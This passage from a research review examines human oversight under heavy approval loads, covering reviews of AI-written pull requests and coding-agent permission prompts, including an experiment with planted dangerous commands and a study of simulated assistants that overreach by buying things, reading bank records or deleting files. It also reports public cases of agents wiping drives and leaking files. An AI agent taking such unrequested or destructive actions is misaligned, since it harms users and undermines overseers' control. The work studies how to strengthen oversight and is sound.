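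Automated review may have made up for the loss, since it spread at the same time, but the evidence on its quality is mixed. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improvements to the code, but developers adopted only 16.6% of the edits AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those from people. AI reviewers made more suggestions, so they may still have prevented many defects. In the few conversations where an AI agent reviewed AI-written code, it was nearly always reviewing its own work (872 of 928), and an agent that has misunderstood a task may well misjudge its own solution. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of developers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, yet 54% said that its comments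 missed important issues at least half the time. Testing whether automated review filled the gap would require comparing changes that received only automated review with similar changes that people had also reviewed, which He and colleagues did not do.

Reverts are also a poor measure of harm, because they cover mistakes that someone notices quickly and can cleanly undo. The security defects that Chromium OS reviewers missed came to light later, and developers repaired them with new code. At the company, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but without records of reported bugs, the researchers could not tell whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI tools had introduced. The test of follow-up fixes is also coarse, because it counts any fix by the same author in the same repository, even to unrelated code, and leaves out fixes by colleagues.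 Authors submitted such a fix within seven days after 45.5% of changes, so a modest increase would be hard to detect.

This weakness in the measure seems the best explanation for the flat rate, because it applies regardless of what the reviewers were catching. The study counts how many pull requests are reverts but doesn't link each one to the change it undid, so it can't show whether silently approved changes failed more often than those with comments. He et al. conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, which is a fair reading. A better test would trace fixes back to the changes that made them necessary, as Paul et al. did.

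### Do people check AI-written changes less?

Studies of public projects disagree about how often people review AI-generated pull requests, partly because they count reviews differently. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing that takes place. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI drew no review or comment from another person, compared with 19.8% of those that people had written alone. Among merged pull requests submitted by an AI agent's own account, only about 2% had no human feedback.

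The account that submits the change probably explains much of this. A developer's check of an agent's work counts as a review if the agent submits the work from its own account, but not if the developer submits it under their own name. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, whereas 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent reviewer. The rate of independent review for agents' work was above or below the human rate depending on whether they counted that developer as independent. Someone who directed the work can catch mistakes, but is a weaker check than a colleague because they may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task, and if they are the only reviewer, nobody else learns how the new code works.

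Evidence on the trend over time is also mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the 14% level for human-written ones by early 2026, which suggests that projects became more careful. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs of the opposite in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Both trends can be real, because more changes may get a review while each review becomes less thorough.

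Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains their results. They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely, whereas these reviewers also commented less. However, the number of comments partly depends on how many problems a reviewer finds, so careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code improved. The agents were updated during the study, and the researchers did not measure code quality. Approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against better code as the explanation. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, but this is consistent with either better agents or growing complacency about them. The median wait for a review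 rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because queues were longer, so time pressure may also have contributed.

Zhong and colleagues found that when people did the reviewing, AI-written code drew 11.8% more rounds of comments than human-written code. This doesn't contradict the finding that many AI-written changes get no review, because a collection of review conversations leaves out changes that nobody comments on. People may skip the easy changes and argue about the rest. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny, or just that AI-written code needs more correction.

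### What reviewers say and what they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about AI-written and human-written pull requests. For AI-written changes, 61.1% said they required more evidence. If they still had doubts, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Respondents also reported relying less on passing tests and more on working through critical cases themselves when the code was AI-written. A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), reports that respondents would spend time on an AI-written change if it was limited in scope and had a clear rationale and an identifiable person to maintain it.

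The company's records partly support this. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the mandate, AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes and took 20% longer from the first human review to merging. They were about as likely to get a human review. Reviewers may have been somewhat stricter with AI-written changes than with others, even as the average change received less attention than before. The decline in scrutiny seems to have come from the number of changes rather than from a belief that AI-written ones needed less checking.

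Even so, the standards reviewers state are weak evidence of how they review. People answering a questionnaire probably think of a change they would take seriously, while logs also include the twentieth routine change of the day. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

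Developers' answers about recent practice matched the logs more closely than answers about standards did. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company in 2026. Of those surveyed, 47% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted more often since colleagues had begun writing code with AI, and 19% said they did so less often. Pressure to review faster had increased for 42% and decreased for 13%. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9% of the people invited to the survey responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

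More than half of the respondents said that reviewing drained them more than before, and 62% said it felt less like mentoring, so some of the loss is in teaching, which revert rates don't measure. Using AI to review did not seem to solve the problem. Developers who had done so were slightly more likely to report trouble keeping up, perhaps because those with the longest queues turned to it.

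## Testing approvers with planted dangerous commands

Someone who approves a coding agent's commands sees a line or two of text while the agent waits, and often has to answer another request minutes later. A code reviewer, by contrast, may have hours to read every line of a change. Approvers nearly always say yes, and a 2026 experiment with planted dangerous commands measured how often they approved ones they should have refused.

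A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that carries out the actions the model requests. The model reads the user's task and requests an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The harness checks the request against its settings, and if they neither allow nor block it, displays the request and waits for the user to decide. If the user approves, the harness carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which requests its next action. If the user refuses, the model usually looks for another way to reach the goal. A session can include hundreds of these rounds. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of 21 agent products. They note that asking Claude Code to "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

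Approving commands is one of the clearest cases of required approval at high volume. The prompts look alike, approvers answer them with a keystroke, and few of the requests are dangerous. Approving a command doesn't spread knowledge or improve the code, as code review can, so it has little purpose beyond preventing harm and making someone responsible.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how rare bad requests are with 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can act freely, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person. An automated reviewer refused seven of the 720, or about 1%. If its decisions were roughly right, about 1% of the requests were bad, as in the earlier example in which a perfect reviewer approved 99% of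 requests.

### Prompts that people approve and prompts they remove

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It gave roughly the same figure in May and 97% in August, so the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. The agent may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing, users may have become less attentive, or Anthropic may have counted differently. Even 3% is about three times the share that OpenAI's reviewer refused, so users refuse often enough to stop every bad command, if they refuse the right ones.

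The approval rate excludes commands that run without a prompt because the user has written a standing permission rule for them. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. One common type allows any command that starts with `python`, which in practice allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. It doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about half or about a quarter of users had let the agent run almost any shell command without asking.

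Other users remove prompts without writing a rule. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in that mode. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command starting with `python`.

Removing prompts can be a deliberate choice. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of the agent's steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.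 This is a sensible way to catch a bad approach, which takes time to unfold, but it works poorly against a deletion that takes only a second.

Standing rules also tend to accumulate, much like the exclusions that security teams add to their detection rules. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" clicks widen an agent's permissions and that nothing in current products narrows them again. Approval prompts often encourage these clicks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a Codex prompt that appeared after the user asked the agent to replace one word in a file. One option was to approve and also stop Codex from asking about `sed -i`, which can rewrite any file the user has access to.

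### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the planted-command experiment in August 2026 to support making its automated check the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

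Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the check had let through.

| | Check stopped the command | Check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding one of these testers after the automated check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check stopped but only 5% of those it missed, where a second opinion mattered most.

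Refusals also became rarer as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these rates come from different people. The drop could reflect habituation or a difference in who reached 50 prompts. Suppose that 60% of testers read carefully enough to refuse a quarter of dangerous commands, that the other 40% click quickly and refuse 5%, and that nobody's attention declines during the session. The early refusal rate would be 17%. If only the fast clickers got through 50 prompts, the later rate would be 5%, matching what Anthropic found.

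Some real decline is still likely. Researchers in the phone-app experiment followed the same students for weeks, and those students approved more forbidden apps over time. Anthropic did not report how many testers reached 50 prompts, so the 5% may be based on a small group.

Fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the result. If all the testers had refused dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, they would still have approved 83% of them, compared with the 86% they actually approved. Testers may have brought the habit of clicking yes from earlier work, may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

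The last possibility is the experiment's most serious weakness. Testers had no projects of their own to protect, and they might have assumed that whoever set up the study would not let it damage anything. The results don't show whether this outweighed the extra care that people tend to take when they know someone is evaluating them.

Anthropic also did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which makes the 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous ones hard to interpret. If they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command, so they must have noticed some difference. On the same assumption, the 5% refusal rate after 50 prompts is close to what random refusals would produce.

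The company has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and told customers in the same announcement that business users of the automated mode ship about 25% more pull requests. It also commissioned the study and has not published the commands, so outsiders can't judge how recognisable they were. Willison (2026), an independent software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

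Anthropic's data from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A model graded the harm, and some of the harmful actions in the manual sessions may have run under standing rules, without prompting the user.

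Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March it conceded that the automated mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. This is consistent with the experiment, which measured people answering routine prompts. Someone who knows that a command will alter a production database has a reason to read it, and may well do much better than 13.6%.

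### Why people reject plans but not commands

People rejected 39% of plans and refused 3% of commands, which Anthropic offers as a sign that they look harder at plans. That is plausible, but plans and commands differ in ways that could produce much of the gap even if people paid equal attention to both.

A plan covers a whole task, while a command covers one step of it. If a user refuses 3% of commands, and each refusal is independent, the chance of refusing at least one of 16 commands is 39%. A task that triggers dozens of prompts would therefore draw a refusal at least as often as a plan does. Refusals probably cluster in certain tasks and among certain users, which would lower the 39% figure, but the refusal rate still depends heavily on whether it is measured per command or per task.

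People also object to plans for different reasons than they object to commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026, the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond what the developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan lets the developer catch the first three problems before any work starts, when a sentence of explanation is enough to change course. By the time a command appears, the developer has usually settled the approach and only has to judge whether this step is safe.

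Plans are easier to read than commands as well. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so a reader who knows the task can criticise it without knowing shell syntax. In the word-replacement example, by contrast, Codex asked the user to approve a chain of commands that checked whether a file existed, edited it and then searched it. Plans are also much rarer than commands, so people have less chance to get used to them.

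Anthropic planted only dangerous commands in its experiment, so the 39% doesn't measure how well users would spot danger in a plan. Measuring that would require planting harmful steps in plans and counting how often users refuse them.

### Rules that leave the decision for later

Standing rules could be safer than prompts, because people would decide once, calmly, instead of dozens of times while doing something else. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as attempts to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read the user's bank transactions or permanently delete an old timesheet.

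One group approved or denied every action. The second group decided only on the actions that an automated review had not let through, which included all seven that overreached. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| How people controlled the assistant | Prompts per person | Overreaching requests approved when prompted | All overreaching actions stopped |
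|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Automated review, then approval | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Writing their own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The people who wrote rules stopped the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when prompted. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. 23 of 35 people chose "ask" even for private information, where "never" would have blocked nothing the tasks required.

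The high approval rate among rule-writers may partly reflect who saw the prompts. People who strongly objected to an assistant reading private messages could choose "never" and avoid that prompt, leaving more tolerant people to answer it. This can't explain the whole difference, because rule-writers approved 133 of the 245 overreaching actions in their group (54%), even counting those they were never asked about, compared with 40% among people asked to approve every action. Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions, and Yan could not establish why. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, and participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

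The setting was artificial, with no real money or messages at stake, and the sessions took about 11 minutes. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, although the gap was slightly larger in the original random sample. Approving an overreaching action wasn't necessarily a mistake, because "overreach" here means something the user had not asked for. A user might be glad of a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed. Much of the overreach was far milder than the commands in Anthropic's test.

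Still, the people who approved every action did much better than Anthropic's testers. They stopped 60% of the overreaching actions and let through 94% of the necessary ones, so they were clearly telling the two apart. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with a bare prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests. Bad requests made up half of the total in that study and seven in 18 in Yan's, but Anthropic's testers saw only one in an entire session. Research on visual search would predict lower catch rates for rarer problems. But Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, which may matter just as much. Either explanation would be a problem for someone who approves raw commands all day, because real prompts are rarely dangerous and are hard to read.

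### Developers' own accounts and reports of damage

Developers' accounts of their own habits are more favorable than the experiment's results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could pick several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they sometimes skipped permissions altogether because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

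About 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 56% said they would never grant an agent full administrative access. If Anthropic's testers had been this careful, far more than 13.6% should have refused a clearly dangerous command. The groups may differ, but people probably also overestimate how often they notice that a request is risky, which they have to do before they can decide to read it carefully.

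Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not much more careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than the rest (70% against 43%), and the association persisted after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Developers who follow the subject may be more honest about their habits, or may use agents for a wider range of work. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that warning people about the risks is enough to make them read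 the prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that destroyed or leaked files or could be misused to do so. Problems with user review were a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge the command (some reports involved both). Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved losses that the user could not fully recover.

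In these reports, missing prompts were a more common problem than careless answers to them. Some users had turned prompts off because there were so many, so the volume of requests may have done its harm by leading people to stop reviewing commands altogether. Public reports can't show how often this happens, because people seldom post about dangerous commands they refused, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions ran without prompts over the same period. The reports do show that the damage is real, including wiped drives and lost personal documents, and that testers in Anthropic's test environment were approving the kind of command that can cause it.

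## What has been tried to restore scrutiny, and what it cost

Researchers have tried to get people to check more carefully before approving something by reducing the number of warnings, making bad items more common, or making approval more difficult. Hospitals ran most of the controlled trials, so the evidence is strongest for drug alerts. The method that changed doctors' behaviour most also delayed treatment for four patients, and the hospital stopped the trial early.

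### Showing fewer alerts

If doctors dismiss alerts because there are too many and most are useless, removing the useless ones should help. Nine intensive care units in the Netherlands tested this between September 2018 and September 2019 in a stepped-wedge trial, in which every unit starts with its existing software and the units switch to the new version in random order. The new software warned doctors only about drug combinations that carry a high risk in intensive care.

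The trial included 9,887 patients. For every 1,000 drug administrations, patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations under the old arrangement and 26.2 under the new one. The reduction was 12% after adjustment for differences between patients and units (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). This result is stronger evidence than a change in override rates, because the researchers counted the drugs patients received.

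However, only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The new software introduced them in the other four, so the 12% combines the effect of removing poor alerts with the effect of adding good ones. The main outcome was also the number of risky combinations, most of which do no harm. The drawbacks were modest. Experts had to draw up the list of high-risk combinations, which other hospitals can now reuse, and doctors no longer got warnings about other combinations.

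A cruder cut in alerts achieved much less. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) studied a Baltimore hospital that stopped showing drug interaction alerts that its commercial database rated "intermediate" and kept the "severe" ones. The share of medication orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Prescribers cancelled 5.3% of the flagged orders in the five months before the change and 7.4% in the five months after.

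Even that small rise may not reflect closer reading. When an interaction alert appeared alone, prescribers accepted 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) before the change and 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) after it. The same rise would have occurred if prescribers had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones.

The alerts that the hospital left alone are a better test of attention. Prescribers accepted 7.7% of duplicate-order alerts both before and after the change, while acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. These comparisons are inexact because some alerts that used to appear beside an interaction alert now appeared alone. After the change, 77% of the alerts that appeared alone were about duplicate orders, and the system raised them even for drugs that doctors commonly reorder within a day. Prescribers therefore still had good reason to expect the next alert to be useless.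 This fits Axelsson's argument that fewer alerts won't restore attention unless a larger share are real.

The Dutch and Baltimore results probably differ because the two projects chose differently which alerts to keep. The Dutch list was specific to intensive care, while the Baltimore hospital relied on a vendor's general severity rating. Weingart and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of drug alerts can account for most of the injuries prevented, so a hospital that knows which alerts those are can remove many of the others and keep most of the benefit.

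### Letting only serious alerts interrupt

A milder approach keeps the less serious alerts on the screen but doesn't make doctors respond to them, which reduces the number of alerts that interrupt their work. *Improving acceptance of computerized prescribing alerts in ambulatory care* (2006) describes a system in 31 Boston-area practices that interrupted doctors only for high- or critical-severity alerts. Over six months the system produced 18,115 alerts, of which 29% interrupted, and clinicians accepted 67% of the interrupting alerts.

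That is a high acceptance rate, but there was no comparison group. The designers had also been selective about which alerts to include, so the ranking may not explain the result. A few years later, doctors at the Harvard-affiliated practices that Slight and colleagues studied accepted only about 40% of interruptive interaction alerts, although milder alerts there didn't interrupt either. The earlier Boston figure covers several kinds of drug alert, so the difference doesn't show that attention faded.

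*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked the most dangerous orders, while the other displayed all alerts alike.

| Alerts that doctors accepted | Ranked by severity | Not ranked |
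|---|---|---|
| All interaction alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate is weak evidence of attention, because doctors could not override those alerts. The moderately severe alerts are more informative because doctors at both hospitals could dismiss them, and they accepted nearly three times as many where the display ranked them. But the comparison covers only two hospitals, so differences in staff, patients or habits could explain the gap. The doctors who saw unranked alerts also accepted the most severe ones more than three times as often as the rest, so they were distinguishing between alerts to some extent without the software's help.

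Doctors tend to prefer fewer interruptions. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital clinicians asked for flags instead of pop-ups, and for batches of alerts to clear "when you have a minute to go through them". The risk is that they never get to the batch. A high acceptance rate for serious alerts doesn't measure how often doctors miss something in the milder ones.

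### Making it harder to say yes

A hard stop is an alert that nobody can dismiss on the spot, so overriding it takes more work than heeding it. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tested a version at two Philadelphia hospitals. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls it a "nearly hard stop". The alert blocked doctors from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding more likely. A doctor who still wanted both drugs had to call the pharmacy, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

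The university's ethics board at first rejected the trial because it considered the hard stop so obviously effective that withholding it from a control group would be unethical. The trial went ahead in August 2006, with 1,981 clinicians randomly assigned to either the hard stop or the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist called the doctor. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. That happened after 111 of 194 hard stops (57.2%) and 20 of 148 alerts in the control group (13.5%).

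The board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited up to three days for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None were harmed, but David Bates, a Boston doctor who wrote an accompanying editorial, argued that going without the antibiotic was riskier for such patients than the interaction. Strom thought the doctors had probably become distracted partway through the order and never called.

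If that is right, the trial counted failures as successes, because a doctor who forgot to call had not reordered the drug within ten minutes either. At the control group's rate, doctors would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the hard stop led them to drop about 85 more. Four delays among those 85 is about one in 21. Whether the hard stop was worthwhile depends on how many serious bleeds the 85 dropped orders prevented, which the trial was too small to measure. Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops only for cases with no acceptable exception, such as prescribing the acne drug isotretinoin to a pregnant woman.

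A weaker obstacle showed no benefit in another trial at the same university. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert about taking warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs (NSAID) customized alert*, prescribers had to pause and enter a "reason for override". Clinicians who received this alert dropped the order in 114 of 464 cases (25%), compared with 154 of 560 (28%) for those who received an ordinary commercial alert that required no response. The odds ratio for going ahead with the order was 1.22 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.16), so the trial found no sign of a benefit but could not rule out a moderate one.

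The two trials involved different drug pairs, so they aren't directly comparable. But a phone call takes several minutes and involves a second person in the decision, while giving a reason takes a few seconds. Doctors elsewhere often picked "Other" or whatever reason let the order through, and people would probably respond the same way to an approval gate that asks for a typed justification.

The password system at Hokkaido also required doctors to contact a pharmacist, yet they abandoned only about a third of the flagged orders. This suggests that even a call may change fewer decisions than the Philadelphia figures imply. Nasuhara and colleagues noticed that some doctors cancelled an order at the alert, thought about it, then re-entered it and asked for the password. The Hokkaido count treated those orders as overrides, but the ten-minute limit in Philadelphia would have missed many of them.

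Doctors at Hokkaido distinguished between drug pairs. They went ahead with 35 of 43 orders that combined two kinds of cholesterol drug, but abandoned 10 of 17 that combined an iron supplement with a diarrhoea drug. But every override required a call, even for repeat prescriptions to patients who had taken both drugs for months. Nasuhara and colleagues suggested switching off the alert once the same doctor had overridden it for the same patient and drugs. This would reduce calls, but one approval would then cover that doctor's later orders of the same drugs for that patient.

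An alert can also do harm when doctors obey it. Bell and colleagues describe a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten the course of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

### Planting known threats

Airports test screeners with fake threat images, which also make threats less rare. Screeners see one several times a shift and learn at once whether they caught it. Some experimental evidence suggests that more frequent threats improve detection. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports on a 2013 study in which newly trained screeners searched five sets of bags. Weapons and bombs were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners detected them better in the fourth set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth.

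Practice could explain part of the gain in the last set. Screeners may also have become more willing to call any bag suspicious, which would mean they stopped more harmless bags too. And airports plant far fewer fakes than an experimenter can, usually in 1% to 4% of bags.

Screeners who catch more of the fake threats also seem to catch more real ones. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry actual prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a smaller share of the items in covert tests (79%) than of the planted images,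 so a 90% score on planted images doesn't mean a 90% chance of stopping a bomb.

Planted images are easier to spot partly because some look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues consulted screeners, who saw an artefact or an implausible scene in 65% of the images where software had put the threat among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it was inside a bag. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search the same images and found that threats lying at odd angles were easier to spot. They estimated that without such images the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

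Familiarity with the fake images may matter more. In the data Buser and colleagues analysed, the average screener saw 345 fakes every six months, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 each. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, but over four years many screeners must have seen the same ones again. Average scores rose over that time, and the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or at recognising the fakes.

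Scores are also noisy. Psychologists measure this with reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted their data well. Screeners needed about 100 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. They needed 214 on average for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. In the last six months of the data, when nearly everyone scored highly, more than half of the screeners hadn't seen enough images even for 0.7.

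The main drawback of planting fake threats is that people adapt to the tests. Screeners who only ever see fake threats may assume a bag is safe when they are told its image contained no fake. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests too, which also cover searches by hand. Planting fakes adds little work, since the airport added them to 2.9% of images and screeners looked at a bag again after finding one.

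Researchers have also used planted images to measure how quickly screeners' attention fades. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes a study of checkpoint screeners in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high, at first by 2% and then faster. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, but according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how performance changes over that time. Many airports would prefer longer turns because frequent rotation is awkward to staff.

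### Making people answer for their decisions

An organisation can also try to hold reviewers accountable for errors they miss, which may otherwise have few consequences for them. Psychologists tested this in the 1990s on people using automated aids, as part of research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated cue instead of checking.

*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment that shows how strongly people can rely on an automated aid. Eighty students flew simulated flights and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an aid that told them when to act, and they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt on six of 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid gave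 a wrong instruction on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

Students who had the aid underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still didn't check it, although a glance at the gauges would have been enough. The aid was useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

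Telling people they are accountable doesn't reliably restore scrutiny. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also linked the benefit to whether people felt accountable.

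The pilots' result came from an analysis after the fact, and nobody assigned pilots to feel responsible. Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. If so, an employer couldn't produce the same result with a policy or a signature.

In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, and notes that there is little research on accountability when people work with machines.

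Accountability therefore seems to work only when people feel answerable for getting the decision right. Many workplaces hold reviewers to something else, such as the number of claims or alerts they get through. Accountability for misses alone creates another problem, as when analysts who feared blame from clients escalated nearly everything.

### The remedies side by side

The table includes the changing warnings from the phone-app experiment, because none of the remedies above acts directly on habituation.

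| Remedy | Cause it acts on | Best test | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show only high-risk alerts | Volume and useless alerts | Randomised switch in nine intensive care units | 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations | Expert time to choose the alerts, and no warning about the rest |
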